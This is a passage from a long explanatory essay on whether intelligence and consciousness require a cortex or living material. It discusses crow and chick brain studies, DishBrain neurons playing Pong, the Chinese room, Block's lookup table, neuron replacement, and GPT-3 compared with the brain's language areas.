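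Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, also matured into different types in chick and mouse, whereas inhibitory neurons, which quieten others, were much alike. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern, with some exceptions: neurons in one associative area of the bird brain have gene activity similar to that of neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. It also found that the inhibitory cells were very similar and the excitatory ones similar to varying degrees, with the closest match again between that associative area and the deep layers.

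Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged. This assumes that circuits with a common origin must also develop in the same way and from the same part of the embryo. Not everyone accepts that assumption, and Zaremba and colleagues found that two regions of the bird pallium with different embryonic positions became more alike in gene activity late in development, so a cell's starting place does not always fix what it becomes. Specialists interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about the studies. Maria Tosches thought the studies vindicated Luis Puelles, the anatomist who had argued for separate origins, while Onur Güntürkün thought they fitted Karten's view better.

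Separate origins would make the bird evidence stronger, since evolution would then have produced clever animals twice, with different excitatory cells. But convergence also gives the objector some support, because if two lineages independently arrived at the same wiring, it may be necessary for intelligence in vertebrates rather than incidental. Tosches says there are only limited ways to build an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates".

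Two facts weaken this argument. The shared circuit is sensory, so at most it would show what complex perception needs. And octopuses can open jars, solve puzzles and escape from tanks, although their brains, which are also made of neurons, are structured very differently from those of vertebrates.

### What "cortex-like" can mean

If "cortex-like" means having six layers, crows are evidence against the claim that general intelligence needs a cortex-like substrate. They plan and track time and number using a brain area that lacks those layers.

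If "cortex-like" means any circuit that does work similar to a cortex's, then a crow's pallium qualifies because of what it does. Anything else that did the same work would also qualify, so the substrate requirement becomes the functional criterion it was meant to oppose. Someone who holds this version cannot rule out a machine because of its material. They have to find some work that a cortex does and the machine doesn't.

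The usual statement of this dilemma leaves out a middle position, which requires a particular pattern of connections but not a particular material. *The conscious crow* discusses one candidate, in connection with consciousness: a network of many specialised modules joined through a core of highly connected hubs. Both mammals and birds have such a network, and the NCL is the largest hub in the bird's. This requirement is stricter than "does similar work", since two systems could do the same work with differently connected parts. In Marr's terms, it is closer to the algorithm than to the task. The requirement might be true, but wires or a simulation can have the same pattern of connections as living cells, so it would exclude some machines and admit others.

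The objector can concede that intelligence doesn't require a cortex but insist that it requires neurons. Birds, mammals and octopuses all have neurons, so studying them cannot show that intelligence is possible without neurons. This limits what we can infer about computers from crows. But the claim that intelligence requires neurons is new and needs its own argument. It isn't enough that all known intelligent animals have neurons, for the same reason that studying healthy adults could not show which of their features intelligence requires. Arguments that consciousness needs living material are a separate matter.

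### How general is a crow?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the original claim was about *human-like* intelligence. No crow has learned a human language or proved a theorem, and perhaps the human kind of flexible behaviour requires a layered cortex even though the crow's kind does not.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't establish a special role for the cortex. The experiments show that some planning and some abstraction are possible without layers, and they leave open whether an unlayered pallium has a limit below human intelligence. Mice have a six-layered neocortex and no language, so layers alone cannot explain the difference between people and crows, though they could be one of several necessary ingredients. Neuron numbers could also explain much of the gap. A crow has somewhat over 700 million neurons in its forebrain, according to Ströckens and colleagues'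 counts, while *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives a figure of 86 billion for the whole human brain. No bird has the tens of billions of neurons needed to separate the effect of layers from the effect of numbers.

The reply also raises the question of what it would mean for an animal to have general intelligence. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) distinguishes two meanings. In the broad sense, it is the ability to reason and behave flexibly, including in situations that are new to the animal. A specialised routine lacks this flexibility. For example, a digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and its food inside, and if it is interrupted at any point, it has to start the whole sequence again. An animal's memory could be similarly specialised, so that it is excellent at remembering where it has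 hidden food but no better than its relatives at anything else. So it matters that the crows in the planning experiment used tools that were new to them.

The second meaning is statistical. Suppose we give a hundred mice a maze, a test of telling smells apart and a barrier to get round. If the mice that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. They can summarise it with a single number for each mouse, its score on a common factor called *g*. In people, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test results and predicts how well people do at school and at work.

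Finding *g* in a species doesn't prove that its members have general intelligence in the broad sense. According to one model that Burkart and colleagues discuss, abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others develop. Researchers therefore need to test further whether an animal's *g* reflects reasoning and flexibility. Burkart and colleagues found that rodent studies increasingly met such criteria, but that the question was "strikingly underexplored in primates or birds".

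Neither measure is quite what we need for the dispute about machines. *g* describes how individuals of one species differ from each other. If every crow were equally intelligent, crows would have no measurable *g*, while a species that could do only three simple things might have a strong one. Measuring general intelligence, in the sense of breadth and depth of competence, requires testing an animal on many different tasks. Crows have passed several, in separate experiments with a handful of birds each. This supports the view that their intelligence is flexible but falls well short of showing that it is general in the way ours is.

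### Neurons that play Pong

The opposite question is whether cortical neurons are enough. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes DishBrain, a system built to test whether cortical neurons in a dish could learn to play a simplified version of *Pong*, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

They grew cortical cells on a chip covered with tiny electrodes. Some of the cells came from rodent embryos, and others came from human stem cells that the researchers had turned into cortical neurons. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the experiment, puts the number at about a million cells per chip. The game worked as a loop:

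1. Electrodes in one "sensory" area of the culture gave pulses that depended on where the ball was.
2. A computer read the electrical activity in "motor" areas and moved the paddle accordingly.
3. The culture then received different stimulation depending on whether the paddle had hit or missed the ball.

In the third step, Kagan and colleagues could not reward a dish of cells with points or food, so they relied on the *free energy principle*, a theory that nervous systems act to make their input more predictable. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity in ways that produce more hits.

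Kagan and colleagues reported "apparent learning" within five minutes of play, which they did not see in the control conditions. Further experiments indicated that this learning depended on feedback about the effects of the culture's own activity.

Much of the criticism was about vocabulary. The title calls the neurons sentient, which most people take to mean able to feel. Kagan and colleagues meant something much weaker, roughly that the culture responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in 2023 that the results justified neither "sentience" nor "intelligence". They were clearly right about "sentience", since a thermostat that adjusts its own settings also responds adaptively to input, and nobody thinks it feels anything. "Intelligence" is more defensible if it means only getting better at something through feedback, but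 that has little to do with *general* intelligence, and many very simple programs can do it too.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study using the same system, compares rodent and human cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error. It measures sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves for a given amount of practice. The cultures did better when both had only a short time to play, though deep reinforcement learning programs learn to play *Pong* extremely well without that limit. The finding covers only one game, but it suggests that living neurons have an advantage in learning from little experience, which is a good reason to study them.

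These cultures contain the cell types that the substrate requirement specifies, including some human cells, and nothing in the results suggests that they can do more than adjust to a simple signal. So cortical neurons are not sufficient for general intelligence. One could reasonably object that a film of cells on a chip isn't a cortex, because it lacks the layers and long-range connections and has had neither a body nor a childhood. But anyone who makes this objection accepts that the material matters less than its organisation and history. Cortical neurons are not sufficient even in a whole mouse, which has a complete neocortex, a body and a lifetime of experience, but nothing like human generality.

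None of this counts against the cortex being necessary, because a cortex could be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient for it. Only studies of animals or machines without a cortex can test whether it is necessary. So far, studies of birds have tested this for planning, timing and number, but not for conversation or mathematics.

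## The Chinese room and the lookup table: does it matter what is inside?

Studies of crows and cultured neurons cover only the kinds of brain that evolution and laboratories have produced. To test the functional criterion itself, philosophers imagine machines that give all the right answers by methods that seem to involve no thought. The best known are John Searle's Chinese room, which is about understanding, and Ned Block's lookup table, which is about intelligence. A third thought experiment, in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain's neurons, is about consciousness.

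### A man with a rulebook

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose that in one story a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program with a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story.

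Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands a story and that the program explains how people understand it. He accepted the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, and the rules tell him how to match characters across batches and which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. After a while, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also ask him about stories in English, and he answers those questions equally well. Someone reading the answers could not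 tell that anything was different, but he knows what a story is about only when it is in English.

The argument then goes like this:

1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand the Chinese stories.
3. So running this program isn't enough to understand Chinese.
4. The same would be true of any other program, so no program is enough by itself.

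Searle's explanation is that a program has syntax but no semantics, because it specifies what to do with symbols of a certain shape but not what they mean. *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the reason for treating this as a matter of logic: one formal system can be interpreted in indefinitely many ways. If so, something other than the rules must make the characters mean anything about hamburgers.

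A language model runs on a digital computer, and a clerk could in principle do its arithmetic on paper without knowing what the words meant. So if the Chinese room argument works against Schank's program, it also works against ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT is not a book of rules about restaurants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle intended to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. He did not mean that they must perform badly. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, and he grants that his adding machine can calculate, although nothing in it is *about* numbers. So the argument isn't evidence against general intelligence. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that Searle's 1980 article doesn't address consciousness and that he later extended the argument to it.

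### Could the whole room understand?

Critics at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and that this system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. In response to this *systems reply*, Searle imagined the man memorising everything and doing all the work in his head. Everything in the system is then in the man, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either.

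That last step is doubtful. Imagine someone who has memorised a chess program as rules about marks, with no idea that the marks stand for moves. He could beat strong players by post, yet he couldn't tell you how a bishop moves. The skill belongs to the procedure he is carrying out, and he doesn't have it in the ordinary way. The two sides disagree about whether understanding can also belong to a procedure, and memorising the rules doesn't settle that.

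Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes what the man knows. His opponents can reply that rules good enough to answer any question about hamburgers must contain information about hamburgers, whether or not the man can see it. Searle accused them of begging the question by insisting that a system that passes Turing's test must understand. The accusation is fair, but Searle also begs the question when he assumes that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't.

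He also complained that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. A stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so under some description it runs a program, but nobody thinks it understands anything. This objection is less convincing, because someone would have to invent a new code for every meal to read a stomach's output as conversation, whereas the room's answers make sense to anyone who reads Chinese.

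Schwitzgebel thinks the main weakness of the Chinese room argument is its reliance on the intuition that nothing in the room understands. We picture a man leafing through a thick book. To match the best language models, he would have to carry out hundreds of trillions of instructions without error, which would take tens of thousands of lifetimes. Intuitions about familiar cases may be useless at that scale. Schwitzgebel concludes only that we need an argument for or against the room's understanding, and he thinks a better one starts from the fact that the room is a mimic.

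The systems reply therefore blocks Searle's inference from the man to the system, but gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot, with a camera and motors to connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that he wouldn't know they came from a camera. He is right about the man, but if a word refers to hamburgers partly because of a reliable connection with hamburgers, that connection can exist without the man knowing about it. Searle also correctly pointed out that by adding the robot, the critics gave up the claim that shuffling symbols is enough for understanding.

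### Water pipes and rainstorms

In the *brain-simulator reply*, the program instead copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story and answers questions. Defenders of the reply ask whether we can deny that a machine running this program understands without also denying that she does.

Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The rules tell him which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that neither do the pipes or the two together. He said the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's *causal powers*, meaning its ability to produce understanding and other mental states.

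Searle's answer to the brain simulator reply is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. The man turning valves does a job that chemistry does in a brain, and nobody expects the chemistry of a synapse to understand Chinese. If the pattern of firing doesn't produce understanding, something else about neurons must, and Searle doesn't say what. He says that anything capable of producing mental states must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he presents this as a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce them. If it is trivial, we can't use it to work out whether pipes or chips have those powers.

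Searle points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched and one of photosynthesis makes no sugar, so he sees no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. But whether a simulation produces the real thing depends on what is simulated. A computer that simulates a person adding 34957 and 70764 produces a real sum, and one that simulates a mathematician well enough to prove a theorem produces a real proof. General intelligence, in the sense of competence, is like the sum, while consciousness may be more like the rain. Understanding is harder to place because philosophers dispute what it is.

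Searle argued that a program isn't enough by itself to produce a mind, whatever material runs it, but he did not think that only brains like ours could have minds. He said that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that Martians might have mental states with brains made of different stuff. He thought that whether other materials could produce a mind was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. So he is a poor authority for the claim that intelligence needs a cortex.

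Searle also used biological likeness as evidence of mental states. We credit dogs and monkeys with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. Searle thought we would credit a perfectly lifelike robot too, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. This is the evidential reading of the origin objection. It works only if the program accounts for the behaviour *without* understanding, which the Chinese room was supposed to establish.

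### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked whether intelligence could be nothing more than the capacity to converse sensibly. He considered the strongest version of this view, that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. This version doesn't depend on how gullible the judges are. It also covers intelligent people who are paralysed or playing dumb, because they still have the capacity.

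His counterexample starts from the fact that people can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations. Imagine that a team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep them consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine, which works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
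2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They continue in this way until the hour is up.

The lookup-table machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The grandmasters supply the brilliant moves, so the games are no evidence that the man himself is brilliant.

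Block denies that the machine is intelligent because of how it works now, not because of its origin. He says in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no clever programmers. His argument rules out one way of producing replies but doesn't require any particular alternative, including human-like processing. He imagines Martians who converse with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles, and he says that denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". In another note, he disagrees with Searle, saying that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols by rule are intelligent.

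Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour and not its inner processes. The machine is like a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This comparison is natural for the machine that the programmers built but harder to apply to the one that arose by accident, because that machine is not repeating anyone's words.

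If Block is right, the functional criterion needs a small revision. "Doing what the capacity consists in doing" would have to mean *working out* what to say, because if it meant only putting out the right words, the lookup table would have general intelligence. The revised meaning is also closer to what we expect of a competent person. It excludes the table, which only looks up its replies. In Marr's terms, the revised criterion rules out one algorithm but places no restriction on implementation.

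### Why nobody could build it

The obvious complaint is that the machine is impossibly large. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a conversation of 300 words, which is about two minutes of talk. Any of the 10,000 words could stand in each of the 300 places, so the number of possible strings is

10,000³⁰⁰ = (10⁴)³⁰⁰ = 10¹²⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one whole string, the machine would need the atoms of 10¹¹²⁰ universes.

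Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10³⁰⁰ conversations. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each remark, so the number of entries grows only with the interrogator's words. If the interrogator contributes half the words, that machine still needs about 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

Other assumptions lead to the same conclusion. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings for an hour-long test of a hundred sentences. Schwitzgebel imagines Searle's rulebook as a lookup table for five minutes of Chinese. He assumes one character per second, chosen from 3,000, and estimates that the table would fill about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pages.

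Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the capacity to converse sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and would be impossible under any laws of physics. But we can imagine a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible and the whole table fits inside a head. Block is right, so behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

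The table still doesn't explain any machine we might actually meet. Ten trillion words of training text contain at most ten trillion (10¹³) stretches of 300 words. Even a model that stored all of them would have a continuation for almost none of the conversations people might start. A model that keeps replying sensibly to new remarks must be doing something other than looking answers up. This answers the crudest version of the exam objection from the start of the report, because no candidate can have seen all the questions.

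The model's method may still be shallow. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA looked for key words, and might answer a remark about someone's father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People who explored what ELIZA could do were rarely fooled for long. The size of the table rules out pure lookup, but to tell tricks from reasoning we have to test a system on problems where the tricks fail, or examine its inner workings.

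The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed accounting for the size problem by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system. Block is right about that, but the condition is very weak and doesn't favour a brain over a computer.

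### Replacing neurons one at a time

A machine could meet any condition on intelligence and still have no experiences. The main argument that consciousness could exist in another material starts from a brain that is already conscious. Tom Cuda gave a version of it in 1985 and David Chalmers another in 1996. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), describe it roughly like this:

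1. Replace one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have done.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person says and does the same things.
3. Repeat this until the whole brain is silicon.
4. The person still reports being conscious and says that nothing changed along the way. If we trust people's reports of their experience, we should accept that a silicon brain can be conscious.

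Step 2 already preserves everything the person can do, so their competence survives. Only step 4 is specifically about consciousness, and it is weaker than it looks. As Schwitzgebel points out, the chips would produce the same reports whether or not any experience remained, so the reports aren't evidence either way. Mays raised a similar objection in 1952, when he suspected that a machine's report of toothache came from a gramophone record.

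Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block dispute step 1. A neuron does much more than pass on electrical pulses. The time a signal takes depends on the lengths of the cell's fibres, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. Its membrane has tens of thousands of channels that react to different chemicals. Nitric oxide drifts through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and the supporting glial cells also affect what a neuron does, and many changes build up inside it for a long time before they alter its firing. A chip would have to reproduce the consequences of all this, and these critics think probably only another living neuron could.

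The argument requires replacing billions of neurons with chips without changing what the person says. Each chip may not need to match its neuron perfectly, since neurons die and their chemistry varies through the day, and we stay conscious. For a single replacement, a chip that differs from a neuron no more than the neuron itself varies during a day seems good enough. But if small errors accumulate across all the replacements, we lose the guarantee that the final report will be the same as the original person's.

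Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the critics' objection although they believe that consciousness can exist in other materials. The two positions are consistent, since the objection removes one argument for conscious silicon but leaves open whether silicon could be conscious in some other way. The objection has even less bearing on intelligence, because a machine doesn't have to copy a person neuron by neuron to solve problems.

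### Does consciousness need life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and ties consciousness to being alive. In Schwitzgebel's account, Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson appeal to the concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-creation, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. A living thing constantly makes and repairs its own parts, takes in energy to stay stable, and maintains a boundary between itself and everything else. Things can therefore go well or badly *for* it. A program has no comparable stake in its own continued existence, and the computer that runs it doesn't rebuild itself.

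This view is attractive because a living body has features that people associate with having a point of view, including a boundary between self and world, a kind of unity, and something to lose. If Seth is right, today's language models are not conscious, however well they talk. The conclusion wouldn't extend to intelligence, since proving a theorem doesn't obviously require a metabolism.

Schwitzgebel thinks that defenders of the view have explained why autopoiesis is appealing but have not shown that consciousness requires it. Other arguments from biological analogy have the same gap. He also thinks a machine might be capable of autopoiesis. A solar-powered robot could seek out energy, detect and replace its faulty parts, keep out harmful materials and even build copies of itself. It would not make its own parts at the chemical level, as a cell does. Someone who shares Seth's view could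 insist that the chemical level is what matters, but they would have to explain why.

### Consciousness of another kind

Pober and Schwitzgebel offer a way to keep what is right in these biological objections. They call a property *substrate flexible* to the extent that different materials can realise it. Flexibility comes in degrees. For example, a cup can be made of glass or ceramic but not air. Flexibility also depends on how narrowly we describe the property, since many materials will do for a corkscrew, but far fewer for a corkscrew of moulded plastic in one exact shape.

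Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block may well be right that human-like consciousness needs something almost exactly like human neurons, because it may depend on fine details of how those neurons work. But consciousness of some kind is a much broader category, and we can infer little about it from the difficulty of copying a human brain. An octopus, if it is conscious, presumably doesn't have human-like consciousness.

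Pober and Schwitzgebel's own argument is about aliens. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies. If only one galaxy in a billion ever produced a technological civilisation, there would be a thousand such civilisations, and most scientific estimates are far higher. These species are unlikely to share our chemistry. Some might build their proteins from different amino acids, and life in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, might use silicon alongside carbon. Astronomers assume, without evidence to the contrary, that the Earth has no privileged position in the universe. By the same reasoning, Pober and Schwitzgebel say, we should not assume that only the species with our chemistry are conscious.

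The argument depends on the claim that we would otherwise be suspiciously lucky. One could answer that we had to be in the lucky group, since a species without experiences would never consciously wonder about its luck. The principle is also presented as a default assumption, which a good theory of consciousness could overturn.

Block holds that similarity to humans, at the right level of detail, is the only sufficient ground we have for attributing consciousness to anything else. He also called it chauvinism to deny that his Martians were intelligent. These positions are compatible because the Martians' articles in our journals are evidence of intelligence but not, in the same way, of experience.

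Even if the aliens are conscious, it doesn't follow that a computer could be. Silicon in an alien's proteins is very different from silicon in a chip. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what to conclude from this. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives us a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept other materials, it is arbitrary to exclude chips if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Neither sees good evidence that any existing machine is conscious.

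## GPT-3 and the brain's language areas: how far the comparison holds

People also use biological analogies to argue in favour of AI. If a language model processes sentences much as the human cortex does, it at least partly meets the production requirement, whatever it is made of. One detailed version of this argument comes from a forum discussion about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths.

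### Cannell's two conclusions

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) estimated the computing power needed to run a machine as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought it 75% likely that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough. Jacob Cannell, who had criticised a draft, continued the argument in the comments.

Cannell claimed that language models and the language areas of the cortex perform mostly the same computations on very different hardware, "because the task itself determines the solution". He also thought that these areas almost certainly learn by prediction, as the models do. At first he called the match "obvious and uncontroversial". Byrnes said he was fairly sure that several researchers would disagree, named them, and added himself to the list. Cannell replied that his wording was partly tongue-in-cheek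 and that he meant only the language areas, but he maintained that experiments had already settled this narrower claim.

He concluded that GPT-3 is comparable to the language areas, so anyone comparing the model with a brain should use those areas rather than the whole brain. He also concluded that making GPT-3 larger would no more lead to general intelligence than making the language areas larger would. The first conclusion is favorable to GPT-3 and the second is not, but both depend on the same premise.

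In Marr's terms, Cannell infers that models and brains use the same algorithm because they perform the same task. This inference isn't valid in general, since a schoolchild and a computer add the same numbers by different methods. It is more plausible when a task is so difficult that few methods succeed, and predicting human language may be such a task. We need evidence about what models and brains do to determine whether it is.

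### Counting operations

The two men also compared how much work each system does. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If a signal crosses each of them once every ten seconds on average, that makes 10¹³ signals a second, and both men counted one signal as about one arithmetic operation. Suppose that a tenth of this activity goes on language and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which is about how long it takes to say a word. The language areas then need

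10¹³ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹¹ operations.

For GPT-3, Cannell rounded the parameters up to 2 × 10¹¹ and counted two operations for each. He also counted two passes through the network, because Byrnes had compared a thought to one pass forward, which produces a prediction, and one pass backward, which during training works out how to adjust the connections. That gives

2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 2 = 8 × 10¹¹ operations.

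The result depends heavily on the figure for the brain:

| Operations per second, whole brain | Language areas, 0.3 seconds | GPT-3, two passes | Which does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹¹ | GPT-3, by a factor of 2.7 |
| 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | language areas, by a factor of 3.8 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹¹ | language areas, by a factor of 3,750 |

Cannell called the totals in the first two rows roughly equal, given how uncertain the inputs are. Byrnes took his starting figures from a report by Joe Carlsmith, which gives ranges of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 1 to 100 operations per signal. The third row uses the top of both ranges. Byrnes gives reasons for staying near the bottom of both, and the rough equality depends on those reasons being right.

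Even if the totals were equal, a graphics chip might not run the language areas as easily as it runs GPT-3, because GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word, while the cortex uses only a few of its synapses at any moment. Cannell estimated that a chip designed for GPT-3's kind of arithmetic would need about 10¹⁷ operations a second to imitate a brain that handles 10¹⁴ signals, because most of those operations would be multiplications by zero.

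Cannell made a similar comparison for training. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹² or 10¹³ operations a second, their language areas have done 10²¹ or 10²² operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, which is 30 to 300 times as many. He called the smaller gap "fairly close". He thought the cortex needs far less language than GPT-3 because it is in effect a much larger network, and larger networks learn more from each example.

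These calculations counter the claim that the brain must devote vastly more processing to language than any computer could. They are not evidence that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas compute the same thing, since programs as different as a weather forecast and a video game can use the same number of operations.

### Two networks that look alike

Byrnes replied to the claim about shared computation with a thought experiment in which the human visual cortex is a convolutional network. This kind of artificial network applies the same small detector, such as one for edges, at every point of an image. Scientists in this scenario have never thought of convolutional networks and know only fully connected ones, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They test whether the visual cortex is a fully connected network, and the evidence looks good because similar features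 appear in similar layers. The cortex learns from fewer examples than a fully connected network and probably handles strange images differently. But many experiments would not reveal these differences, and the scientists would announce a false conclusion.

The example shows that two systems can learn to represent the same things without having the same design. Any two good systems for recognising animals will each respond differently to cats than to dogs, so we should expect their responses to correlate even if they work in different ways. Byrnes argues that the differences show up instead in how much data each system needs and how it handles unfamiliar input. He accepted that GPT-3 and the cortex have something in common, and his own estimate relied on it.

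### How to predict a brain from a language model

The experiments that Cannell had in mind ask how well the inside of a language model predicts recordings from a brain. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, describe the standard procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Volunteers read or listen to sentences while a scanner or a set of electrodes records activity in their language network. A scanner gives one number for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue.
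2. The researchers run the same sentences through a language model and save the activations of its units, *a*₁ to *aₙ*.
3. For each voxel, they fit a linear map. They look for weights that make *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *wₙaₙ* as close as possible to the recorded activity, with a penalty for large weights.
4. They use these weights to predict the activity for sentences that they left out of step 3, and calculate the correlation *r* between the prediction and the recording.
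5. They divide *r* by the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score anyone could expect from such noisy recordings. They usually get it by measuring how well other people's brain activity predicts this person's.

Researchers use the penalty and the unseen sentences because the map has so many weights. GPT2-XL, a predecessor of GPT-3, has 1,600 activations per layer for each token, and one widely used set of recordings covers only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a map can fit the recordings used to train it almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones.

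Dividing by the noise ceiling makes the results sound stronger than they are. Suppose that the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the recordings and that the noise ceiling is also 0.3. The score is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, or 100%, but the model explains only *r*² = 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%, of the variance in the recordings. The division is legitimate, because scanners pick up head movements and much else that no theory of language should predict. But a score of 100% means that the model predicts one person's recordings about as well as other people's recordings do. A model could reach that score by tracking anything the volunteers have in common, including things that have little to do with language.

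Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to compare 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) report in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that GPT2-XL did best, and that on one set it explained 100% of the variance not due to noise. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word.

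Cannell quoted this study and two others. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King (2022) compared many models to find out what makes their activations resemble the brain's, and claimed in their title only that brains and algorithms "partially converge". Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found that successive layers of GPT2-XL match successively later activity in the language areas. They also found that surprising words set off processes in the brain that have no counterpart in the model, the sort of discrepancy Byrnes warned about. GPT2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's, so the comparison with GPT-3 was an extrapolation.

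Mahowald and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion than Cannell from such results. A model's activations contain enough information to predict the language network's responses, so the two correspond to some degree, but not one-to-one. For instance, models also learn to predict where a line of text will break, which isn't part of ordinary human competence in a language.

### What the scores pick up

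Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. In the set that had produced the 100% figure, volunteers read passages of three or four sentences, and a scanner took one image after each sentence. The earlier researchers had randomly split the sentences into one group for fitting the map and another for testing it, so the fitting group often included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. That is a problem because the fMRI signal changes slowly, so two images taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading.

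To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no language, only information about which brain images came from the same passage and how close together they were. It beat GPT2-XL in both experiments in this dataset, and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When they kept each passage together, so that no test sentence had a neighbour in the training data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers by how well they predicted brain activity almost reversed.

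They then asked what GPT2-XL still predicted under the fairer test, by comparing it with simple features of the sentences:

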